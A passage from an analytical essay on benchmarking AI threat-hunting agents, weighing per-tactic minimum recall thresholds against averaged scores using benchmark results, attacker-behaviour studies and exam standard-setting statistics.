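These recalls are far above the 4% in the Cyber Defense Benchmark. The models are newer, but the tasks also differ. Here the agent starts from an alert, and it can report an address once without submitting the time of every related log record. Specialised tools explain little of the difference. When Amouyal and colleagues limited GPT-5.5 to database queries and a threat-intelligence lookup, its findings recall fell from 94% to 86% in the simplest set-up.

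### A test with results by tactic

*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) reports separate results for three ATT&CK tactics: Lateral Movement, Persistence and Exfiltration. It tests models rather than agents. The model reads logs in fixed chunks instead of searching a database, and it has to report each relevant action with details such as its time. Some logs come from attacks the researchers ran themselves, and the rest come from OpTC, a public dataset from the American defence research agency DARPA.

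The OpTC results allow all three rules from the two-agent example to be tried on real models:

| | Lateral Movement | Persistence | Exfiltration | Pooled recall | Tactic average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3 of 19 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 32% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 of 19 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 48% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 of 19 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 20% | 52% |
| GPT-5 | 1 of 19 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 24% | 60% |
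| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 of 19 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 48% | 77% |

At a 50% threshold, all five models pass on the tactic average but fail on pooled recall and the per-tactic minimum. In the two-agent example, pooled recall hid Agent A's failure on Exfiltration because that tactic had few events. In OpTC, the weak tactic has the most events, so pooled recall exposes the weakness and the tactic average hides it. Of the three measures, only the minimum reliably reveals a weak tactic, but its result for Exfiltration is based on just two events.

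The minimum score does separate the models on the researchers' own attacks, which included five instances of each of three tactics. In the more compact of two log formats, GPT-5 found all five data thefts but only two of the persistence mechanisms and one of the lateral movements. Its 53% average would pass a 50% threshold, but its 20% on Lateral Movement would not. GPT-5 mini averaged 60% but also failed on Lateral Movement. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored at least 50% on all three tactics.

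The same two Gemini models did very badly on a fourth task, deciding whether an alert was real. They labelled 18 of 21 harmless chunks of log as malicious, while GPT-5 labelled 3 and the other two models none. A rule based only on recall would therefore have selected the two models with the most false alarms.

Anand and colleagues warn against using the benchmark to rank models, because changes to the prompt or the log format helped some models and harmed others. A per-tactic pass rule doesn't avoid this problem, because GPT-5 mini's recall on Persistence fell from 80% to 40% with raw Linux logs of the same five attacks.

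### A minimum for each job

Elastic tests models for use in its own security product. Each model runs the same agent to investigate the same simulated attack, with 21 prompts in seven categories, including threat hunting, alert analysis and writing detection rules. A judge who can't see the models' names scores the results from 1 to 10. If the agent skipped tool calls that the task needed, its answer gets at most 6, however well written it is. The cap applies even to correct answers, because an agent that calls a file malicious without looking it up is only guessing.

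An earlier version of the results, Elastic's *Large language model performance matrix*, rated each model Excellent, Great, Good or Poor for each use. A model rated Good or Poor was "not recommended for that use case". This set a minimum for each use, but a customer could avoid a model for one use and still choose it for another. Under Simbian's rule, by contrast, one weak tactic disqualifies an agent from all unsupervised work.

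Elastic's approach works because a customer decides which job to give a model. It is harder to apply to tactics, because a defender doesn't choose which ones an attacker will use. A preview version of Elastic's matrix also has an "Overall" column, which a hurried buyer may read first. That would be a mistake, because Elastic found that the ranking of models changes from one category to another.

Elastic excludes attempts that ended in an error or a timeout from its quality scores and reports them separately. A model could therefore have an excellent average and still fail to respond on a third of its tasks, and an agent working unsupervised would miss an investigation each time that happened.

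### Success at a given price

None of these scores includes cost. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) argues that cost should be reported alongside success, because an agent in a security operations center (SOC) spends money on every model call and paid lookup. The study used Boss of the SOC, a public contest by the software company Splunk in which players investigate a website defacement and a ransomware attack. The contest has 31 scored questions worth 10,300 points in total, and using hints reduces the points for a correct answer.

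Their method is to count a question only if the agent solved it within a budget $b$:

$$S(b) = \frac{\text{points from questions solved at a cost of at most } b}{\text{all points}}$$

Raising the cap $b$ shows whether more spending would improve the score. For DeepSeek v4 Flash, doubling the cap from $2.10 to $4.20 per question raised the score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. Allowing Claude Opus 4.8 more than $0.80 per task added 18.8 points on a set of hacking challenges but only 2.6 on the defensive questions.

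They also divided each model's total cost by its points, and ran a control in which models saw only the questions, with no logs and no tools:

| Model | Share of points | Cost per 1,000 points | Share of points from the question alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.9% | $2.98 | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.1% | $3.55 | 18.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | $3.52 | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.7% | $3.44 | 13.1% |
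| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | $6.76 | 54.9% |

The cost figures are useful for comparing models of similar quality, such as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra. Using cost per point as a pass rule would add a new kind of compensation, because a low price could make up for missed evidence. Luna is slightly cheaper per point than Terra but earned 860 fewer points. The figures also leave out analysts' time and the damage from attacks the agent misses, which could easily exceed a difference of a few cents.

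The last column is a bigger problem for anyone setting a threshold. The contest dates from 2017, so the models may have learned some of its answers in training. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (50.5%) would all meet a 50% pass mark without opening a log. Kassianik and colleagues conclude that public tests of SOC work need such no-log controls before anyone treats their scores as a measure of skill.

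### The objection to exam questions

SentinelLABS's *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)* argues more generally that the four benchmarks it criticises turn security work into isolated questions. Someone else has already decided what to ask, which analysts often find the hardest part. SentinelLABS is the research arm of SentinelOne, which competes with Microsoft and CrowdStrike, and those two companies helped create two of the four benchmarks.

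*CyberSOCEval* (2025), by Lauren Deason and colleagues at Meta and CrowdStrike, tests malware analysis and the understanding of threat reports. The questions are multiple-choice with several correct options, and a model has to select exactly the right set. According to SentinelLABS, models scored from the teens to the high twenties in percent on malware and about 43–53% on threat reports, far above chance. An answer that misses one correct option scores zero, just as a wrong random guess does, so the percentage doesn't show how close the wrong answers were.

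The objection applies less to an agent that has to search logs and write a report, as in SecRespond or LEGION. SentinelLABS acknowledges that ExCyTIn-Bench comes closer to real work, but points out that it still consists of questions. SentinelLABS also complains that none of the four benchmarks measures how long an agent takes to detect or contain an attack. The newer tests have not fixed this. Elastic records response times, but SecRespond would give an agent the same score even if its clean-up plan arrived after the attacker had finished.

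SentinelLABS also objects that all current benchmarks use language models to evaluate language models, often from the same company, but this is too sweeping. By its own account, *CyberSOCEval* uses a model to help write the questions but a fixed calculation to score the answers. LEGION checks indicators by matching text, and the Cyber Defense Benchmark checks submitted times against an answer key. The risk is greater where a model judges open-ended reports. Wang and colleagues reduced it by using judge models from three companies and comparing their judgments with a human expert's.

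### Which models the scores describe

The tests cover models from about the past two years, and a result from one generation may not apply to the next:

| Test | Newer models tested |
|---|---|
| Anand and colleagues | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 |
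| Amouyal and colleagues | GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Kassianik and colleagues | GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 |

None of these papers includes the strongest public models as of December 2026, which are Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Microsoft has added one stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, to its results on the benchmark by Chakraborty and colleagues. The blog post reporting that run gives the top three scores as 0.624 to 0.685. The paper's two best models scored 0.624 and 0.637, so the 0.685 is presumably Mythos Preview's.

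Newer models would probably clear some of the thresholds that earlier ones narrowly missed. In SecRespond, the average planning score rose from 56.4% with Opus 4.5 to 65.7% with Opus 4.7, or 59.2% if its refusal counts as zero. But newer models don't always improve, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored slightly lower than the smaller Gemini 3 Flash on both detection and planning.

The same model can score differently at different times. Kassianik and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the Splunk questions twice in July, before and after OpenAI verified their account, and its score fell from 91.4% to 78.8%. They don't attribute the drop to the verification, since OpenAI's systems and other conditions may also have changed. With a pass mark of 80%, the model would have passed only the first time.

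## Does a defender need to detect every tactic?

In several of these tests, a per-tactic minimum would reject models whose averages pass. Chona and colleagues don't explain why one weak tactic should outweigh everything else an agent finds, but attackers' behaviour suggests a reason:

1. Attackers can choose which tactics to rely on.
2. They will learn where an agent is blind.
3. A blind tactic therefore lets whole attacks through.
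4. So an agent needs a minimum on every tactic.

Attackers skip tactics, and there is some evidence that they adapt to defences. But an agent that can't detect one tactic misses the whole attack only if it also misses everything else the attacker does.

### Attacks that skip tactics

Most attackers on record use only some of the tactics. In *Investigating co-occurrences of MITRE ATT&CK Techniques*, Rahman and Williams (2022) counted the tactics in MITRE's entries for 115 attacker groups and 484 pieces of malware. The median group had used 7 of the 14 tactics then in ATT&CK, and the median piece of malware had used 5. The number per group ranged from 2 to 14.

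| Tactic | Groups and malware that used it |
|---|---|
| Defense Evasion | 85% |
| Command and Control | 79% |
| Execution | 76% |
| Discovery | 75% |
| Persistence | 53% |
| Collection | 51% |
| Credential Access | 28% |
| Initial Access | 25% |
| Exfiltration | 25% |
| Lateral Movement | 16% |
| Resource Development | 10% |
| Privilege Escalation | 5% |
| Reconnaissance | 3% |
| Impact | 2% |

Some of these shares are far too low. Every intruder has to get in somehow, yet only 25% of the entries include Initial Access, probably in part because four-fifths of the entries are for malware, which often arrives after the break-in. Rahman and Williams also seem to have counted each technique under a single tactic. More than a third of the entries include a technique for starting programs automatically at boot or logon, which ATT&CK lists under both Persistence and Privilege Escalation, but the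 share for Privilege Escalation is only 5%. The entries also come from public reports, which omit whatever the investigators couldn't see. But a group's entry combines all its known intrusions, so a single attack may have involved fewer than 7 tactics.

Records of individual breaches also suggest that many attacks are short. Verizon's *Event Chains & Attack Paths* (2019), part of the telecoms company's yearly study of breaches, found that short attack paths were much more common than long ones. Black Duck, a software security company, says the vast majority of the breaches had fewer than five steps. Verizon's steps are broad actions such as "hacking" or "malware", so they don't correspond directly to tactics, and many of the shortest paths are employees' mistakes or misuse of their access. Misuse can still be an attack, though, as when a departing employee downloads the customer list, which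 takes no stolen password or malware.

Ransomware gangs sometimes skip Exfiltration. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) analyses 661 incidents its response teams handled between November 2024 and October 2025. Investigators confirmed data theft in 49.77% of the ransomware cases and thought it possible in another 4%. In many of the others, the attackers presumably encrypted the data without stealing it, though missing firewall logs often made this hard to confirm.

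Even Command and Control, which 79% of MITRE's entries include, may be rare in ordinary breaches. According to Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026*, a summary of Verizon's latest figures, only 16% of cases involved command-and-control functions, and attackers increasingly get in the same way ordinary users do. An attacker who logs in through a company's own remote-access service has less need for malware that connects back to the attacker's server.

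Attackers can avoid many tactics, but their goals limit which ones. A spy may not need Persistence or Lateral Movement, but still has to gather the data and get it out.

### How attackers adapt

An attacker can learn about some blind spots without touching the victim's network. MITRE publishes each product's results action by action, and Shen and colleagues found that alerts were weakest on techniques under Command and Control, Collection and Exfiltration. When MITRE's testers sent stolen data out over a control channel they had already set up, products recorded 43.7% of the attempts and raised an alert on 22.6% of those, or about a tenth of the total. (Products did better on most of the weak techniques in the next round.)

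The tactics an AI agent handles poorly may be predictable too. *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (2026) describes a small language model trained to name the tactics in incident descriptions and logs. The model tended to be more accurate on tactics that appeared more often in its training data. This may not be true of larger models, but if it is, an attacker could guess that an agent will be weak on tactics that public reports seldom describe.

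Well-resourced attackers also come back repeatedly and adjust after each attempt, according to *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin. The paper draws on intrusions that the American arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin saw between 2004 and 2010. It divides an intrusion into a "kill chain" of seven phases, from researching the target to acting on the objective.

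In their illustration, one group attacks three times in seven months. In December, the defenders block the delivery of the malware and discover that it exploits a previously unknown software flaw. In March, the group exploits the same flaw but packages and delivers the malware differently, which defeats the earlier defences at those two phases. A defence at another phase still stops the attack, and by June the defenders have protection at most phases. The attackers get round the defences they have met, but they reuse the flaw because replacing every tool for every attempt would cost too much.

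Sophos found little sign of such ingenuity in 2025, when only five of the 30 most common attack tools differed from the year before. Attackers most clearly exploited the time of day, launching 88% of their ransomware outside business hours. An AI agent that works through the night would help cover those hours, whichever tactic it scores lowest on.

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) reports that attackers mostly use AI for familiar methods. The median attacker sought AI help with 15 documented techniques, but fewer than 2.5% of observations of AI-assisted malware involved techniques that were rare in existing malware. Verizon found one large shift, with software vulnerabilities overtaking stolen credentials as the most common way in, but this was a change of technique within one tactic, Initial Access. In Sophos's cases, compromised logins still dominated.

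A per-tactic minimum offers little protection when attackers change how they carry out a technique. In MITRE's 2020 round, every product recorded the testers packing stolen files into an archive. In the 2022 round, only 1 of 30 did. Shen and colleagues take this as a sign that attackers can carry out one technique in completely different ways. An agent could meet a 50% minimum on Collection in a test and then miss an attacker who collects files another way.

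This evidence neither shows nor rules out that attackers choose tactics to exploit weaknesses in a particular defender's tools. The incidents that Sophos and Verizon studied end in October 2025, and attackers with capable AI agents can now try many more routes with little effort. Simon Edwards, chief executive of the testing company SE Labs, told Poireault's readers in September 2026 that attacks by autonomous agents were one reason businesses needed its new PIVOT test.

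### When one detection is enough

Bejtlich (2009) argues in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* that a defender "only needs to detect one of the indicators of the intruder's presence" to start responding. He was answering a claim often made by security specialists, that an attacker has to succeed only once, and he replied that intruders have the same problem as defenders. Each further machine an intruder enters adds to the risk of discovery. Hutchins and colleagues likewise hold that one successful defence breaks the whole chain of steps in an attack.

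If an agent detects each stage $t$ of an attack with probability $p_t$, and the stages are independent, its chance of detecting at least one is

$$P = 1 - \prod_t (1 - p_t)$$

Suppose these probabilities equal the recalls of the two agents in the opening example. Agent A had 90% on Execution and on Discovery, 40% on Credential Access and nothing on Exfiltration, while Agent B had 55–60% on all four. For an attack that uses all four tactics:

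$$P_A = 1 - 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.6 \times 1 = 0.994$$

$$P_B = 1 - 0.45 \times 0.45 \times 0.433 \times 0.4 = 0.965$$

Agent A fails the 50% minimum, yet it would miss only 6 such attacks in 1,000, while B would miss 35. The comparison changes when the attacker can leave out some tactics:

| Tactics the attacker uses | A catches | B catches |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 99.4% | 96.5% |
| Execution, Credential Access and Exfiltration | 94% | 92% |
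| Credential Access and Exfiltration | 40% | 83% |
| Exfiltration alone | 0% | 60% |

Agent A's inability to detect Exfiltration is a serious problem only if the attacker can also avoid both Execution and Discovery. If the attacker has to run even one stage of Execution, A is slightly ahead again. Missing a tactic therefore lets whole attacks through only if the attacker can reach the goal without using any tactic the agent detects well.

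A per-tactic minimum guards against this on every route. If an agent has at least a 50% chance of detecting each stage, its chance of catching an attack with $k$ independent stages is at least $1 - 0.5^k$, which is 50% for one stage, 75% for two and 94% for four. The evaluator doesn't have to know which routes attackers will take. But the rule rejects A even for a company whose attackers can't avoid Execution.

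Even B's 83% on the two-tactic route might not stop a persistent attacker. An attacker who tried four times would have a 53% chance of getting through at least once if the defender learned nothing from the failed attempts. Hutchins and colleagues expect defenders to learn a great deal, since each failed attempt reveals tools that the attacker will probably reuse.

### Misses that come together

An agent's chance of detecting a stage of an attack can be higher than its recall, because a stage usually leaves several events and the agent needs to find only one. Suppose an agent finds 4% of malicious events, roughly Claude Opus 4.6's recall in Simbian's test, and a stage leaves 40 of them. If the misses were independent, the agent would have an 80% chance of finding at least one. The chance is much lower when the records of one action look alike, because an agent that overlooks one will probably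 overlook the rest.

Misses at different stages can also be linked. The hypothetical agent that found all of one attack and none of another had 50% recall on each of four tactics. The formula therefore gives it a 94% chance of catching an attack, but it caught only one of the two. When misses overlap as much as the recalls allow, the chance of at least one detection falls to the highest single recall. That would be 90% for A and 60% for B across all four tactics, and 40% for A and 60% for B across only Credential Access and Exfiltration.

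An unmonitored machine has this effect, because it hides every stage that takes place on it. MITRE included such devices in its 2025 product tests, and Forrester reports that they were a blind spot for many vendors. Sophos found unprotected systems in 29% of its cases. If 10% of attacks took place entirely on machines that sent no logs, A's detection rate over four tactics would fall from 99.4% to 89.5% and B's from 96.5% to 86.8%. A tester calculates recall only over logged events, so their recalls would stay the same and a per-tactic minimum wouldn't reveal the problem. Bejtlich qualifies his own argument in a similar way, saying that detection depends on how much the security team can see, which other departments often decide.

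An agent's misses can also be linked across tactics because it investigates well. If it finds one suspicious login and investigates further, it may uncover the whole attack, but if it misses that login, it may find nothing. A formula that treats the misses as independent would then exaggerate how many attacks the agent catches. An evaluator can avoid the formula by counting the attacks in which the agent found something.

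### Detections that come too late

A detection after the attacker has finished doesn't prevent the damage. In Sophos's cases, data theft took place about 79 hours after the start of the attack but only 1.87 hours before detection. (Customers who called in a response team after an attack had succeeded probably make late detection look more common than it is.)

If only detections before the theft count, the formula excludes Exfiltration. Over all four tactics, A stays at 99.4% because it never detected Exfiltration, while B falls from 96.5% to 91.2%. On the route with only Credential Access and Exfiltration, A stays at 40% and B falls from 83% to 57%. B's Exfiltration detections may still limit the loss if the theft goes on for weeks, or help the company find out what was stolen.

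*Incident Detection Paradigms* (2009), on Bejtlich's TaoSecurity blog, admits that intruders are harder to detect when they stay for less time and take less data, but counts the shorter stay and smaller theft as good news for the defender. That is reasonable for espionage, where a short visit usually yields less, but it doesn't apply to sabotage, because a program can wipe a company's disks quickly.

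Early detection isn't always enough either. In the attack on the Polish heat and power plant, the defender received an alert about credential theft months beforehand. That should have been the only detection needed, but the destructive attack still went ahead. An early alert ends an attack only if someone acts on it and shuts the intruder out completely.

SE Labs intends its PIVOT test to capture such differences. The test follows whole attacks and separates products that interrupt an attack before it can do significant harm from those that detect something but still let the attacker move further into the network. SE Labs expects to publish the results in January 2027.

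### Missing steps in MITRE's attack graphs

Shen and colleagues studied how much a single missed step matters, using the attacks from MITRE's 2022 round. They drew each attack as a graph whose points are the attacker's steps. A line joins two steps if a process created in the first carried out the second, or if the second read a file that the first had written. Techniques that only describe a step, such as the use of encrypted communication, don't get their own point. They then kept only the steps that a given product had recorded and counted the separate pieces of the graph that remained.

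The attacks involved six machines, so a complete record has six pieces, or five if the product has no Linux sensor. Of the 30 products, 25 recorded enough to connect the steps correctly. Rapid7's record broke into 13 pieces, Cylance's into 11 and Cisco's into 10. Deep Instinct and ReaQta had no Linux sensor, and their records broke into 9 and 6 pieces.

One of the attacks started with an emailed Word document that downloaded a malicious library, `adb.dll`. The standard Windows program `rundll32.exe` loaded this library, which then carried out the later steps. A product that missed the loading of `adb.dll` would struggle to connect those later steps with the email. Word also loaded a malicious library, `VBDUI.DLL`, but missing that step would leave the graph connected. In both steps a program loads a library, and recall weights them equally. An agent could therefore score well on a tactic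 and still miss the step that an analyst most needs to reconstruct the attack.

Shen and colleagues also counted plain log records, so the 25 products may not have raised an alert on any of these steps. MITRE's protection tests show more clearly what the products did with the data. Each of the nine tests had 22 vendors, except the Linux test, which had 17. The share of products that blocked the attack ranged from 53% on Linux to 95.5% in the two easiest tests.

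In those two tests, 21 of the 22 products eventually blocked the attack, but some did so later than others. Most stopped the Word attack as soon as the document was open, and 19 had reacted by the time Word downloaded and ran malicious files. In the other test, the attacker logged in over remote desktop with stolen credentials, downloaded a malicious program and ran it. Only half of the products blocked the program when it started and contacted the attacker's server. The rest blocked it only once it was collecting information about the system. A score that records only whether a product blocked the attack gives early and late blocks the same credit.

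Four of the other tests used separate pieces of what had been a single attack in the detection test. The pieces gave products less context, and 16, 12, 15 and 20 of the 22 products blocked them, respectively. The hardest piece to block had only two steps, in which the attacker copied the contents of the C drive and the Windows registry. Shen and colleagues conclude that a single step is often not enough to make a product act. The lack of context may not fully explain the results, because the researchers also describe the methods in the three hardest pieces as stealthier. But Verizon's 2019 study of simulated breaches also found that defenders failed to stop short attack paths substantially more often than long ones. Both results suggest an attacker gains by leaving out stages.

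### Where a minimum is justified

A company facing attackers who repeat familiar methods should mainly care how many likely attacks an agent would catch. Most of these attackers run commands and explore the network, so an agent that is strong on Execution and Discovery has several early chances to detect them. Agent A would be a reasonable choice for that company. If the formula's assumptions held, a rule that rejected A in favour of B would cause the company to miss nearly six times as many of the four-tactic attacks.

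The case for minimums rests on attackers who pick a particular target, can get in with a valid login, and can avoid noisy methods or try again. State-backed spies fit this description, as do some ransomware gangs and dishonest employees. Even against them, an agent only has to be strong on at least one tactic along each route to the attacker's goal, early enough to make a difference. A tactic needs its own minimum only when some route includes no other tactic where the agent could catch the attacker in time.

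By this test, detecting one of Execution, Discovery, Persistence, and Command and Control can often make up for missing another. The argument barely supports a minimum score for Reconnaissance or Resource Development, since defenders can't see much of that activity and the attacker still has to break in afterwards.

Impact should have a minimum score if the agent can stop the destruction as it begins, as the EDR product did in Poland. An agent that only searches old logs would report destruction the staff already knew about. Exfiltration should have a minimum where thefts are slow, because stopping a spy partway through protects the data not yet taken. The case for a minimum is weaker when thefts are over within an hour.

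Credential Access is important when stolen passwords are the attacker's goal or give access to everything else. In Sophos's cases, attackers took a median of 3.4 hours after getting in to go after Active Directory, which manages accounts on a Windows network. Data theft typically came about three days into the attack, so detecting the move against Active Directory would often leave time to respond.

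The argument is strongest for Collection. An employee who steals files with an ordinary login may need only Collection and Exfiltration, and only Collection happens before the files leave. Collection is also among the hardest tactics to detect, because the thief does much the same things as honest colleagues. In MITRE's tests, products recorded 95% of the testers' attempts to collect email but raised an alert on only 38% of those they recorded. Collection was also a weak tactic for Claude Opus 4.6 in Simbian's benchmark.

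## Choosing the threshold and showing that it is met

If a tactic such as Collection needs its own minimum score, someone has to choose the number and test whether an agent reaches it. Chona and colleagues chose 50% for every tactic. Examiners have worked on both problems for decades, and much of what they have learned applies to AI agents. It suggests that the 50% minimum needs a better justification than it has been given, and that about 100 attack procedures are far too few to determine whether an agent meets the minimum for each of 13 tactics.

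### Where a number could come from

A pass mark expresses people's opinions about what is good enough, so no calculation can find the right one. Zieky and Perie write in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, the ETS guide for policymakers, that even a perfect panel could not find a "true" cut score, because none exists. But the people who set the mark can form their opinions by a stated procedure that others can check.

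Some examiners skip this step. Trainee intensive-care doctors in Zhejiang, China, need 80 points on each of seven parts of their final practical exam because the province requires it, according to *Analysis of OSCE-based clinical competency assessment among critical care medicine residents*. A Californian medical school used to fail students who scored two standard deviations below the mean, about 8% of them. From 2011 it required 60% in each of three skills and 65% overall, and the failure rate rose sharply. *Competency-based Standard Setting for a High-stakes Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)* says the school made this change "in a rather arbitrary manner". Simbian's 50% is therefore not unusual, but these examples don't justify it.

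One way to do better is the Angoff method, which William Angoff described in 1971 and credited to Ledyard Tucker. A panel of 10 to 15 experts first agrees on what a borderline candidate is like, meaning one who only just deserves to pass. For every question, each expert estimates the probability that this candidate would answer correctly. The experts compare estimates, those with the highest and lowest explain their reasons, and anyone may revise. Each expert's probabilities add up to the score that expert expects from a borderline candidate, and the pass mark is the average over the panel:

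$$c = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_{ij}$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is expert $j$'s estimate for question $i$, with $J$ experts and $n$ questions.

For threat hunting, attack procedures would replace the questions, and the borderline candidate would be an agent only just fit to work unsupervised. Suppose a panel considers three ways of stealing passwords from LSASS memory and expects such an agent to detect the theft 90% of the time with Mimikatz, 70% with ProcDump and 50% with Task Manager. The expected score is 2.1 out of 3, so the threshold would be 70%. For three data thefts hidden in ordinary web traffic, the estimates might be 50%, 30% and 25%, which gives a threshold of 35%. It would be a coincidence if the panel's estimates gave a threshold of 50% for every tactic.

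Few people have seen an agent that is only just fit to work alone, so judges have to guess how one would perform. Zieky and Perie recommend checking these guesses against real results. The choice of method also matters. *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* compares three pass marks for an exam taken by 73 students. The teachers' Angoff panel set a mark of 64.67% and a panel of language models set 64.48%, and both marks failed the same 21 students. The Cohen method, which derives the mark from the scores of the best students, gave 68.20% and failed 26. Since the two panels agreed closely, language models might also be a cheap panel for attack procedures, although a customer could reasonably object to language models setting the standard for other language models.

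A second source is the performance of a reference group. In what Zieky and Perie call the borderline group method, judges pick real people whose skills are just on the line, and the pass mark is that group's median score. A SOC manager could choose analysts who are only just ready to hunt alone, have them search the benchmark's logs, and use their median recall on each tactic as the minimum. This would take a lot of skilled people's time, and there may be few borderline analysts to choose from. But an agent that met these minimums would be at least as good as the weakest person the manager would let hunt alone. If those analysts found 90% of the Execution procedures and 30% of the Collection ones, a 50% minimum for both would be too low for Execution and too high for Collection, where the analysts themselves would fail.

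Using other AI agents as the reference group would be cheaper but less informative, because the best agent would pass even if all of them performed poorly, as Claude Opus 4.6 would have in April.

### What a miss costs

The third source is the expected cost of missed attacks. Suppose a company saves $S$ a year by leaving an agent unsupervised, and its analysts would otherwise have caught the attacks that the agent misses. It faces $N$ attacks a year. In a share $w_t$ of them, tactic $t$ offers the only chance of detection in time, and missing one costs $L_t$. The agent is worth deploying if

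$$N \sum_t w_t L_t (1 - r_t) \le S$$

This is a compensatory rule that weights each tactic by how often it matters and how much damage a miss does. As long as attackers don't react to the agent, a company that only wants to keep its expected losses down therefore has no reason to set a minimum score for every tactic.

If attackers do find the weak spot, all $N$ attacks will go through whichever tactic costs the company most, and the condition becomes a separate minimum for each tactic:

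$$r_t \ge 1 - \frac{S}{N L_t} \quad \text{for every } t$$

With one attack a year and a saving of $200,000, the threshold is 50% for a tactic where a miss costs $400,000 and 90% where it costs $2 million. No minimum is needed where a miss costs $200,000 or less. So even a company that expects attackers to adapt would set the same threshold for every tactic only if a miss cost the same under each. The formula gives Simbian's 50% if the cost of a miss, multiplied by the number of attacks a year, is twice the saving.

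None of these inputs is easy to estimate. A benchmark developer can't know them for every customer, which is an argument for publishing recall by tactic and letting each customer set its own thresholds.

### One number for every tactic

All three approaches would normally give different thresholds for different tactics, so using one figure for all of them has to be justified separately. In an exam for trainee surgeons, for example, examiners set a pass mark for each of eight operations using borderline regression, a statistical relative of the borderline group method. *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence* reports marks ranging from about 37 for removing an infected cyst near the tailbone to 55 for closing an ileostomy. A uniform mark of 50 would have been too strict for six of the operations and too lenient for the other two.

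Tactics also differ in difficulty. In *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning*, the small model that names tactics had precision and recall of at least 85% on the most common tactics, but 71% recall and 42% precision on Defense Evasion. The same recall threshold would therefore be much harder for the model to meet on some tactics than on others, and it would not show that most of the model's Defense Evasion labels were wrong.

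The best argument for using the same threshold for every tactic is that it is simple and hard to manipulate. An evaluator who sets 13 separate thresholds could choose each one to favour a product. A uniform threshold is therefore useful in a public benchmark whose author sells a competing product, but this argument supports any uniform threshold equally well and gives no reason to prefer 50% to 40% or 60%.

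### The chance of passing

Whatever the threshold, an agent's score in a test is only an estimate of its true recall, meaning the share it would find of all the procedures that the test might have included. Simbian's 105 procedures come to about 8 for each of 13 tactics if they are spread evenly. Suppose that the procedures are independent, that the agent either finds or misses each one, and that its true recall is 60% on every tactic. This agent deserves to pass a 50% minimum. The probability that it finds at least 4 of the 8 procedures under a given tactic is

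$$\sum_{k=4}^{8} \binom{8}{k}\, 0.6^k\, 0.4^{8-k} = 0.826$$

The agent has to pass all 13 tactics, and the probability of that is $0.826^{13}$, or about 0.08. On average, it would fall short on about two tactics by chance alone. An evaluator who pooled the same 104 procedures into one score would pass it more than 98% of the time.

The opposite mistake is also common. An agent that finds everything under 12 tactics but has a true recall of 30% on the thirteenth deserves to fail. It passes whenever it happens to find at least 4 of the 8 procedures under its weak tactic, which it does 19% of the time. More procedures reduce both kinds of error:

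| Procedures per tactic | Total | Agent with 60% on every tactic passes | Agent with 30% on one tactic passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 104 | 8% | 19% |
| 20 | 260 | 17% | 5% |
| 50 | 650 | 46% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 1,300 | 80% | almost never |

Even with 1,300 procedures, over 12 times as many as Simbian used, the agent that deserves to pass would fail one time in five. With 8 procedures per tactic, an agent would need a true recall of about 78% on every tactic to pass four times out of five. So the "50%" minimum is much stricter than it sounds for an agent that is equally good at every tactic.

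Rounding can also change an agent's chance of passing. With 9 procedures per tactic instead of 8, an agent has to find 5, because 4 would be only 44%. The 60% agent's chance of passing then falls from 8% to 2%, even though the test provides more evidence.

(These figures also assume that luck on one tactic says nothing about luck on another. If the results rise and fall together, for example because one procedure counts under several tactics, the 60% agent passes more often than 8% of the time, though never more than 83%.)

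### Many log records, few attacks

Thousands of malicious events in a benchmark can still amount to a small sample, because an agent tends to find or miss the events from one procedure together. So forty records of one theft are much weaker evidence than one record from each of forty thefts.

Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, a formula by Leslie Kish that *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies to AI tests:

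$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + \rho(\bar{n} - 1)$$

Here $\bar{n}$ is the average number of events per procedure, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the results for two events from the same procedure. Dividing the number of events by the design effect gives the number of independent events that would be equally informative. For example, 8 procedures with 40 events each give 320 events. If the correlation is 0.5, the design effect is 20.5, and the 320 events are as informative as about 16 independent ones. If the agent always finds either all of a procedure's events or none of them, the 320 events are as informative as 8 independent ones.

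The effect can be large in existing AI tests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examined three popular tests whose questions come in groups. One test, DROP, asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages. When Miller allowed for the grouping, the standard error of a model's score on DROP was three times as large as the ordinary formula gives. On the other two tests it was 1.1 and 1.9 times as large.

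With only 8 procedures under a tactic, Miller's correction may not be enough. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups for methods of this kind, and warns that with 11 to 20 groups, tests meant to be wrong 5% of the time are wrong 8–12% of the time. The procedures also may not be fully independent, because Simbian combines about four of them into each campaign, and an agent that stops searching early can miss several at once. Grouping by campaign might then be safest, but there are only 26 campaigns.

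### Repeated runs and new procedures

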